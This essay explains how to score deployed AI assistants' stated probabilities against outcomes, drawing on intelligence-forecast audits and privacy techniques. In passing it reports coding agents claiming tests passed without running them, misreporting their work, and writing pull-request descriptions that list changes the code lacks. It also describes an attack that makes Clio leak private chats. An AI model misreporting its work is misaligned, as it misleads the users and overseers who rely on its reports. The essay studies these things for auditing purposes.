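# Scoring the Probabilistic Claims of Deployed AI Assistants After the Outcomes Are Known

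## What is scored, and why it is done after the fact

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often tell people how likely something is. To audit those statements, auditors collect them from stored records of real conversations, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the things an assistant called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

A probabilistic claim is a statement that expresses a degree of confidence, in numbers or in words. For example, a user who has applied for a visa and booked a flight might ask whether the visa will arrive before the flight, and the assistant might answer "very likely, around 85%". To score that answer, an auditor needs the event, the deadline, the probability and the outcome.

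The assistant gave a number here, so the probability is clear, but the event is harder to define. Suppose the consulate approves the visa on Tuesday, the flight leaves on Wednesday, and the courier brings the passport on Thursday. The visa did not arrive in time for the traveller, but an auditor who looked only at the approval date would mark the claim true. The deadline may also be missing, if the user wrote "before my flight" without giving the date. Auditors have to fix these definitions before they learn the outcome, or they will be tempted to interpret the claim to suit the result.

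An auditor can score a probability such as 85% only after the outcome is known. Before then, a reviewer can judge whether the reasoning was sensible, but not whether the probability was accurate. Asking the assistant old questions again today is not a reliable substitute for waiting. A newer model may have been trained on data that includes the outcome, and telling it to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably keep that knowledge out of its answer. Stored conversations avoid this problem because their timestamps show that the assistant gave the probability before the outcome.

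### Four kinds of claim

The easiest forecasts to settle are about public events, such as whether a central bank will cut rates in March or whether a strike will close an airport on Friday. The auditor waits for the date and checks the official announcement or the news, without having to contact the user. The main drawback is the wait. The horizon, which is the interval between the claim and the date by which evidence can settle it, may be a day or ten years.

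Forecasts about the user's own life, such as the one about the visa, are harder to score. No public record shows when one traveller's passport came back. The user has that evidence and may mention it later in the conversation, or may provide it if the auditor asks. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people bring subjective personal questions to assistants, using 68,000 prompts from public collections and 140,000 donated by 52 volunteers. They point out that such data often leave it unclear whether the user followed the advice. This matters for scoring because many personal forecasts are conditional. "If you quit, you will probably find something within three months" has no outcome if the user stays in the job. There may also be no fact that could settle a question like "Is this relationship right for me?" Only some of these statements are resolvable claims,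 meaning they are precise enough for evidence to show by a known date whether they were true.

An auditor can check statements of fact with a stated confidence without waiting for events. "I'm 90% sure the museum closes on Mondays" is already true or false when the assistant writes it, and the auditor can look it up immediately. A later check has to use the opening hours of that date, since museums change them. But the auditor often lacks a ready-made independent verdict. On the social network X, users ask the assistant Grok whether posts are true, while other users can attach corrections called Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind. Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. Where a post did display a note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Anyone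 auditing those replies would have to do most of the checking from scratch.

Agents, which edit files and run commands as well as answer questions, also make claims about their own work. "This fix will pass the tests" is a forecast that a test run can check in minutes. When an agent reports that "all tests pass", its command history may be enough to refute the claim. For example, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts, among other things, runs in which the agent claimed the tests passed without having run any.

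Software projects keep unusually good evidence about such claims. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) with the descriptions that agents wrote for them. They rated 1.7% as highly inconsistent, but this figure is rough because their automatic score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled validation set. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched cases by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of these cases, was that the description listed changes that the code did not contain.

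An auditor still has to choose the right evidence. For the claim "this fix will pass the tests", the outcome is the test result, not the maintainer's decision, because maintainers also reject pull requests for other reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that of 600 rejected agent pull requests, 99 had failed automated builds or tests. Others duplicated existing work, which has no bearing on whether the code ran.

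### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Three measures recur in these audits. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. Discrimination is how much higher the probabilities given to true claims are than those given to false ones. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

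An invented example with three claims shows how the Brier score, discrimination and calibration can differ. The assistant gives 85% to a visa arriving in time, and it does. It gives 70% to an airline refunding a fee within ten days, and the airline does not. It gives 40% to a parcel coming by Friday, and the parcel is late. The gaps between probability and outcome are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.40. Squared and averaged, they give a Brier score of 0.224, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Yet discrimination is perfect, because the one true claim had the highest probability. The stated probabilities average 65%, while only a third of the claims came true. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because if the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have at most one of these three claims come true about a quarter of the time.

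A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* describes the opposite case, a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but the probabilities are far too close to 50%. On a set of claims of which 70% are true, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.21 and the second gets 0.24. Lower is better, so an audit that published only the Brier score would rank the uninformative forecaster first.

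Now suppose that the visa comes late. It would be natural to say that the assistant got it wrong, but a calibrated assistant should be wrong on 15% of the claims it makes at 85%, or roughly one in seven. Compare it with an overconfident assistant whose "85%" claims come true only 70% of the time. One false claim is twice as probable from the overconfident assistant as from the calibrated one, which is some evidence, though very little. (A claim made at 100% is different, because a single failure refutes it.)

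A larger sample makes it easier to distinguish overconfidence from chance, as these invented numbers show. If 14 of 20 claims made at 85% come true, the auditor should hesitate to call the assistant overconfident, since a calibrated assistant would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. If 140 of 200 come true, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, provided that the claims are independent. Claims about 200 travellers waiting on the same consulate during one strike would not be independent, because the strike affects them all.

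The same limit applies to human forecasting. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* examined 64 yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus and found too little information to claim that the platform's community forecast was badly calibrated.

Scoring many claims together can reveal a clear pattern. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents built models to predict investment returns and stated the probability that their model would beat a simple historical average on later data. On simulated data, the agents were overconfident. When the agent Opus concluded that returns were predictable, it gave its model a 59% chance on average, but the model won 41% of the time. For the much weaker Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54% and 8%. Adding the stated probabilities to the agents' yes-or-no conclusions barely helped predict which models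 would win, improving the Brier score by at most 0.005.

### What a usage log holds and lacks

An audit draws on the usage log, the stored record of conversations between users and a deployed assistant. The log contains the words the user saw and when they saw them, but usually not the outcome. The traveller reads "around 85%" and closes the window, and the log doesn't record whether they get the passport.

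Sometimes a later message shows whether a claim was right. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, labels the places where users push back, including "failure reports" in which the user says that the agent's output is broken. These labels give some evidence of outcomes, but they overrepresent failures, because people whose code works tend to carry on without saying so. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 coding sessions in which developers visibly corrected or objected to an agent. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work. That figure is a share of pushback episodes, not an error rate, so it leaves out every accurate report that nobody remarked on and every false one that a developer quietly fixed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the claims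 an auditor can score differ systematically from the claims the assistant made.

Coding agents on public projects are the main exception. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, each linked to its pull request. The logs include the agent's commands and their output, so a test result may appear a few lines above the sentence that describes it. Nearly all the sessions come from a single product, GitHub's Copilot agent, and nothing comparable exists for visas. Ordinary conversations are also private. OpenAI notes that developers can sample their own production data, but outside evaluators generally cannot see it.

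### The confidence that the user saw

This kind of audit scores the confidence expressed in the text that the user read, which is only one of at least three things that "How confident was the assistant?" can mean.

Another candidate is the token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. These probabilities can be informative when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, but they are hard to use in the visa exchange. The probability the model gave the token "85" measures how well it fitted the sentence, and could be 30% or 99% without changing how likely the visa is to come. Users normally don't see token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse.

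Researchers also elicit confidence by asking a model for a number it had not given unprompted. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a probability between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and includes the resolution criteria and closing date. This gives tidy data about questions on which an assistant in ordinary use might have hedged or offered no number.

The probability a model reports also depends heavily on how it is asked. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own words and once as the user's. The models gave their "own" answers more confidence, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average depending on the method of asking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues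 (2026) asked coding agents for the probability that a proposed fix was correct. For one fix, which failed, an agent with an ordinary review prompt answered 85%, and an agent instructed to look for bugs answered 25%. If a developer had accepted that fix because of a reported probability, an auditor would need to know which one the developer had read, and could not recover it by questioning the model later.

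Different ways of eliciting a model's confidence can disagree even within one conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared stated confidence with P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. P(True) ranked correct answers well and hardly changed when the researchers repeated the question. Stated confidence did change, but mostly in one small model, and more with the length of the dialogue than with the evidence.

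Internal signals may still be useful. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity contains information about correctness that its stated confidence misses. A developer who found such information could use it to improve what the assistant tells people. But the traveller decides whether to rebook the flight based on the words "very likely, around 85%", and people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, according to research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported by UC Irvine (2025).

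### What researchers have done in public

Most of the steps have been carried out, but in separate studies and on different material. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations and labelled which were worth checking, but did not check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported fact-checks on prompts representative of production traffic (real users' conversations with a released model), but scored no stated probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues scored probabilities against test results, but in an experiment on 100 benchmark tasks, with numbers that no user had received. Auditors of intelligence forecasts have carried out the whole sequence for human analysts.

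Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, even for benchmark questions. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

In early December 2026, searches of preprints, the wider web and the news found no published audit that took a deployed assistant's stated probabilities from its usage logs and scored them against the outcomes. The searches were not exhaustive, and a developer with the logs could have run such an audit without publishing it.

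## Earlier audits of human forecasts

Audits of intelligence reports are the closest complete precedent for auditing an assistant. Intelligence analysts put forecasts in prose for a reader who has a decision to make, as an assistant does for the traveller waiting on a visa, and usually nobody scores those forecasts afterwards. In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, the organisers write precise questions and the participants know they will be scored. The auditors of intelligence reports had to find the forecasts in the text, turn the wording into probabilities and establish what had happened.

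### The Canadian audit

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. Mandel recounts in *Policy Options* that Barnes, who had directed the division, had given the analysts a set of verbal probabilities with numerical equivalents, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but officials saw only the words in the finished versions. Barnes also tracked how the forecasts turned out, which intelligence organisations rarely do because it takes so much time.

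The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes excluded both groups, which left 2,315 forecasts. Of these, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to translate into a number. Another 381 had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. Mandel and Barnes also dropped 48 that came from teams of analysts or had incomplete records. They scored the remaining 1,514, or 65% of the unconditional forecasts.

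Two subject-matter experts from outside the division acted as resolvers, the people who decide from evidence whether a claim came true. They divided nearly all the forecasts between them, so each of those outcomes depends on one expert's judgment. Both experts judged the remaining 50 and agreed on 90% of them.

The analysts did very well, with a Brier score of 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination was also high. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. To measure calibration, Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by stated probability, squared the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averaged the results, weighting by group size. The resulting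 calibration index, which is zero for perfect calibration, was 0.016. This corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points.

Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that were harder or that mattered more to policy, although people usually become overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's studies, who answered researchers' questions anonymously, had been overconfident. But the two groups also answered different questions, and Mandel warns against quick explanations of the difference.

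Mandel and Barnes then tried to correct the underconfidence by pushing every forecast away from 50%. The formula replaces a probability *f* with *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and an exponent *a* of 2.2 worked best, turning 75% into about 92%. After they rounded the results to the division's own scale, the typical gap fell from 12.7 points to 4.6. However, they had chosen the exponent using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they advise other organisations to study their own record before copying it. The rounded version also turns every 90% into 100%, so an official would read "certain" where the analyst had expressed some doubt.

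### What the unscored forecasts could change

The good score might have depended on excluding forecasts that were hard to score. To check, Mandel and Barnes restored the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, counting a partial occurrence as 0.75, a partial non-occurrence as 0.25 and an unknown outcome as 0.5. The Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead restored the forecasts that had no number, treating each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still far better than 0.240.

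In their next study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extracted 3,622 forecasts but could translate the wording of only 2,013 into probabilities, so they left out many more than before. Those 2,013 again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Easy topics did not seem to be the main reason for the good results, because the forecasts that analysts had highlighted as key judgments were as good as the rest, and near-certain forecasts separated events from non-events less well than less certain ones did.

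The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, seriously limit that conclusion because they were too vague to code as probabilities. The analysts may have chosen vaguer words when they knew less, or when a clear answer would have been unwelcome. In either case, the scored forecasts would make the full set look more accurate than it was. Mandel and Barnes tested this by assigning 50% to all the uncodable forecasts, and the full set still comfortably beat several guessing strategies.

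That test is reassuring about the analysts' skill, but it is not a worst case. It scores a vague forecast as 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, but readers may interpret the forecast in a way that scores worse. If, hypothetically, officials read "could well happen" as 70% and only 40% of such events happened, the forecasts as they understood them would have a Brier score of 0.33. The finding of underconfidence also can't be extended to the missing 44%, because nobody can say whether "might" was too timid without first deciding what it meant.

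Audits also exclude material for reasons other than vague wording. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, recovered 248 reports from training courses for Dutch military intelligence analysts and could use 105. Most of the excluded reports, 92 in all, described a situation without predicting anything. Another 30 predicted events whose deadlines had not yet passed, and only six were excluded because they lacked a stated probability.

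### Inferring a probability from the text

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method for texts without the recorded numbers, or terms that could be translated into numbers, that the Canadian auditors could rely on. They applied it to 14 documents, mostly about Iran, Iraq, Sudan and South Africa. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, which state the joint view of several agencies.

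In one audit, researchers began by listing every unconditional forecast in a document, keeping the original wording even where it was vague. One entry, from an estimate on Iraq, was that outside actors would not be "a major driver of violence" there.

Several readers then studied the document and wrote down the probability that the text implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. They were allowed to decline to answer. For the entry about outside actors, two readers gave 80% and 85% and a third declined, so Lehner and colleagues used the average of the two. Agreement among readers was reasonable overall, but some consistently inferred higher probabilities than others from the same texts. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's averaged 62%.

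A separate group of raters judged whether each event had happened. They saw the list of events but not the documents or the probabilities, so they could not tell whether a document had predicted an event or ruled it out. A rater could answer "I don't know", and one rater's verdict was enough if no other rater contradicted it. One rater judged the statement about outside actors in Iraq false and the other did not know, so Lehner and colleagues counted a forecast of about 83% as a miss based on one person's reading of "major driver". Another statement said that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers gave it probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50%, but Lehner and colleagues did not score it because the raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

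The last step adjusts for mistakes in the verdicts. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If raters are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 88% of the time, because two such raters would both be right in 77% of cases and both wrong in 1%. Such mistakes pull the observed frequencies towards 50%. If 75% of a set of events really happened and the verdicts are 90% accurate, an auditor will on average count only 70% as having happened. Lehner and colleagues estimated the probable true frequency from the observed one, trusting a verdict more when two raters shared it. Of 51 forecasts at about 90%, raters had marked 41 as true, or 80.4%, and the adjustment raised this to 84.2%. Across all the forecasts it made little difference. The adjustment cannot correct mistakes that raters share, because if two raters rely on the same wrong news story,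 their agreement makes them look more accurate.

The method produced 237 events, 187 of which received a usable verdict. Calibration was good, with an index of 0.018 and an average gap of 11 percentage points. With a sample this small, even perfectly calibrated forecasts spread over eleven probability levels would get an index of roughly 0.009 by chance.

Discrimination looked poor by comparison. Events that happened had been given an average probability of 74%, and events that did not happen had been given 52%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to selection, because people writing short reports leave out the obvious and prefer to write about what will happen rather than what won't. As a result, 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 70% and 90%, and such a narrow range keeps discrimination low however good the forecaster is. An assistant's probabilities may cluster in a similar way,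 depending on what people ask it. Calibration is less sensitive to this kind of selection, because the auditor can still compare the forecasts at 75% with their outcomes. But measured calibration will be biased if failures are more likely than successes to enter the sample, as they are among coding sessions in which users complain.

Hindsight could also have influenced the inferred probabilities, because readers studied 11 of the documents years after the events. For the other three, Stratfor's forecasts for 2011, readers inferred the probabilities in March of that year. Calibration was about the same for both groups of documents, which suggests that knowing the outcomes hadn't helped readers much. But the second group had only three documents, and their accuracy varied widely. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.10 for the forecast on Sudan and 0.63 for the one on Iran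 and Iraq, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

### Whose forecast did the readers give?

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used inferred probabilities to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Participants traded shares in outcomes for points, and the price served as the probability. The study drew 99 questions from 41 reports and recruited five experienced analysts as readers, with at most four per question. Each reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. The market was off by 0.302 on average and the reports, as the readers interpreted them, by 0.416.

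The reports were hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more. Part of the difficulty came from making the questions precise. Stastny and Lehner give a fictional example in which a passage about a growing risk of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether two groups will clash and cause at least 100 deaths within a week. A reader has to infer a probability for that question from a report that does not include the threshold. But the added precision cannot fully explain the market's lead, because the lead was just as large on the 28 questions that stayed closer to the reports' wording.

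Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the readers had largely reported their own opinions. The probabilities they inferred correlated at 0.52 with their personal forecasts. Those personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the inferred probabilities scored 0.252. In Mandel's view, the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it, whose forecasts got worse when they had to guess what a report meant.

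In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that some correlation between readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they infer from a report is inevitable. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out a website's forecast will produce two closely correlated lists, because both show warm summers and cold winters. A better test compares one reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that *another* reader inferred, since the first reader's opinions cannot have influenced the second reader's answers. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 within the same reader. From the difference, Lehner and Stastny estimated that bias explains about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities. They added that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood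 them, so any bias would help explain the result without invalidating it.

Their first point is correct, and the raw correlation does exaggerate the problem. The remaining difference still suggests that the readers' opinions affected their readings, but the effect can't be measured precisely with five readers, some of whom had only 15 questions in common. The second point would help an auditor of assistants only if the readers resembled the users. If an auditor's staff interpret "likely" using their own knowledge of consulates, the score partly measures the staff's knowledge instead of the assistant's claims.

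A better design would randomly assign some readers to forecast the events without seeing the reports and others only to infer what the reports implied. The auditor could also change the text so that half of the second group read "unlikely" where the other half read "likely". How much the inferred probabilities changed with the word would show whether readers were following the text or supplying their own beliefs. Mandel instead proposes testing the market itself by giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the conventional way, some using the official probability words and some using numbers. That would compare the forecasting methods without anyone having to infer a forecast from a whole report.

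### Where the parallel with assistants fails

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly ten years of the Canadian research. The forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had attached numbers to them. But a new analysis of the same data found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the probability words in their own way, so a report that scores well by the analysts' definitions can score badly by those of the official reading it. Mandel and Irwin recommend that intelligence organisations use numbers in their forecasts and routinely track their accuracy.

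The division that Barnes directed had a scale that matched probability words to numbers. There is no agreed scale for AI assistants, and an assistant may use "likely" for quite different probabilities in two conversations. An auditor therefore has to estimate what probability the word conveys before scoring the claim.

The analysts also wrote for senior officials with known responsibilities, in reports that covered a known period, so Mandel and Barnes could infer a deadline when a forecast did not state one. An assistant answers anyone who types a question, and the conversation may not show whether "soon" means this week or this year.

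A manager reviewed each forecast before a Canadian report went out, and the analyst had usually consulted other experts. Mandel and Barnes describe the resulting forecasts as the product of an organisation, and their figures measure the whole process. An assistant's reply normally reaches the user without human review. Institutional pressure may also explain the analysts' underconfidence. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that constant warnings against overconfidence push analysts too far the other way. The AI agents that built investment models were overconfident, and applying the Canadian correction to an overconfident assistant would increase its error.

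## Getting access to usage logs without exposing users

Mandel and Barnes could read every report they scored, but conversations with an assistant are harder to obtain. People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers, and few expect a stranger to check later how things turned out. An auditor needs conversations that somebody may lawfully use, and must keep the claims in them until the outcomes are known.

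### Where the conversations come from

The developer's own logs are the largest source and the closest to everyday use, but studies of them leave many people out. Anthropic studies conversations with its assistant Claude through a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) excluded business customers and everyone who reaches the model through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. They relied on a privacy policy that lets Anthropic analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI drew most of their data from ChatGPT users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models.

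Both permissions are broad, and someone who gave one probably did not expect an auditor to find out a year later whether their visa had come. People who opt out may also ask different questions from people who don't. Outsiders normally can't check the results, and Tamkin and colleagues note that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit.

Anyone can check an audit that uses a public collection of conversations. WildChat, the best known, gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish their conversations. The earliest conversations date from 2023, so many of the deadlines mentioned in them have passed and an auditor can start scoring at once. But the conversations are with old models, and the users were not typical. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts,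 and that people in another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, were often testing what a model could do. An auditor may find few conversations about visas or lawsuits in either collection.

Donated conversations come with the clearest consent, because researchers can explain the audit before anyone takes part. Cheng and colleagues built a tool to collect such donations for their study of personal questions. Auditors can also ask donors what happened later, such as whether a passport arrived, which makes donation the best source for forecasts about people's own lives. But the samples are small, and donors may leave out embarrassing conversations. The relatives and colleagues they mention have not consented. Other researchers can check the work only if the donors allow the text to be shared.

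A company that runs an assistant for its own customers or staff has logs too, and it may already hold the outcomes. An airline's assistant might tell a customer that a refund will "probably arrive within ten days", and payment records show when it arrived. Developers' studies tend to leave this traffic out, so the company may be the only one able to audit it. Customers learn about the logging from a privacy notice, and employees learn about it from a workplace policy that they can hardly refuse. The company can hire an outside auditor to check the result, but it has little reason to publish a bad result. Each result also covers only one narrow use.

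### Keeping the claim and deleting the conversation

An auditor must wait a year to score a claim like "Your shop will probably break even within a year." During that year, the stored conversation could be stolen, read by curious employees or obtained by lawyers with a court order, so good privacy practice is to delete it early. An audit that scored only the conversations left after early deletion would be limited to short-term predictions.

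One remedy is to extract a short claim record as soon as the conversation ends and then delete the conversation. For the visa, the record might give the event (the passport reaches the applicant), the deadline (the departure on 14 March), the stated confidence ("very likely, around 85%") and a coarse topic (travel). It should include any condition attached to the forecast and keep the assistant's exact words for the confidence, since someone will have to interpret them later. It can omit the user's name, the destination and the reason for the trip.

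The auditor has to check the extracted claims against the conversations before the conversations are deleted. If the assistant wrote "around 85% if you pay for the express service" and the record omits the condition, nobody can find the mistake once the text is gone. During the first few weeks, two people or models could extract the claims independently and compare their records while the text still exists.

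Removing account names causes a smaller problem, which is that the auditor can no longer tell when, for example, 40 claims came from one user and should not count as independent. Replacing each name with a random code would preserve the grouping, but anyone who identified one of that user's records could then identify the other 39. A safer choice is to limit the number of claims per user during extraction and then discard the link between claims and users.

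The remedy works well for public events, since a forecast that the central bank will cut rates in March identifies no one. It fails for many of the forecasts that matter most to the people who asked for them. An invented record might read, "The appeal court will reinstate the head teacher of the island's only school by 30 June; 70%; law." It contains no name, but every neighbour would know who it was about and would learn that somebody, probably the head teacher, had asked an assistant about the chances. A forecast about when a patient with a rare disease will leave the region's only transplant ward exposes someone in the same way.

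The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted guidelines with three tests for anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adopts them for the usage data the company releases. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it to information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The head teacher's record fails all three tests because the case is unique, the court's listings name the parties, and the record suggests what one of them was worried about.

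Removing the details that identify a person also removes the details needed to check whether a claim came true. If a prediction about a head teacher's court case is reduced to "A court will rule for an employee this year", the head teacher is protected, but no one can tell whether the prediction was right.

The auditor could drop such claims, but would then learn nothing about the assistant's legal and medical forecasts. Another option is to ask the user's permission when the assistant makes the forecast. The record could then stay on the user's phone. On 14 March, the phone would display a prompt to confirm whether the passport had come, then send back only the probability and a yes or no. This would also capture private outcomes that no auditor could look up, although many people would ignore the prompt.

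### Clio's summaries and group sizes

Clio lets analysts study conversations without anyone reading them. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio then converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups them into clusters using a standard method called *k*-means. A second model writes a title and summary for each cluster from a sample of the answers, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

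Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with 500 chats cannot form a cluster alone. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the clusters that remained. They call this approach statistical and empirical, because formal guarantees are hard to apply to a system that produces free text.

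Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that all these layers can fail together. They ran a local copy of Clio on data that included synthetic medical chats, and added conversations designed to make it leak. They recovered the targeted chat's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic regards such an attack on the real system as possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling. Anthropic also gave the published results of a 2026 pilot study to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might well know a study's design. A calibration audit is more exposed than most studies, because good practice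 is to announce the method and dates beforehand, which removes part of Anthropic's defence.

Clio's summaries would not be enough for an audit, because measuring calibration requires matching each stated probability with its own outcome. A summary of 300 conversations about visas loses those matches. The scoring would have to happen inside the developer's systems, with only totals released, such as how many claims the assistant made at about 80% and how many of them came true.

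Totals can also expose users. If all 60 immigration appeals in a group failed, anyone who knows that a friend's appeal is in the group learns that it failed. A minimum group size of 50 would not prevent this.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, whatever else they know. The method is to add random noise to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set *E* of possible results,

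Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A lower ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1 and δ is 0, the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a colleague's record was in the data could become at most 23% sure after seeing the results.

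Urania is Google's attempt to give a system like Clio a differential privacy guarantee. It groups the conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary from only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot leak anything from the conversations that the noisy counts did not already contain.

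The privacy guarantee makes the summaries less detailed. When Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chat data, it captured 72% of the topics in an unprotected set of summaries at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Google has since used Urania on real users' image requests, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) presents one of the newer methods and compares it with Urania.

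A calibration audit loses much less, because it publishes a few counts instead of thousands of topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor accepts at most five claims per user and sets ε at 1. Removing one user then changes the number of true claims in a bin by at most five. The auditor adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. The scale of the noise is the largest possible change divided by ε, or 5, and its standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 7 claims.

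| Claims in the bin | Privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.35 points | 0.9 points |

In a bin of 200 claims, an error of 7 moves the observed frequency by 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the error from chance. In a bin of 2,000, the same error moves the frequency by 0.35 points, which hardly matters. Each user contributes at most five claims across all the bins, so the same level of noise protects all the bins together at an ε of 1.

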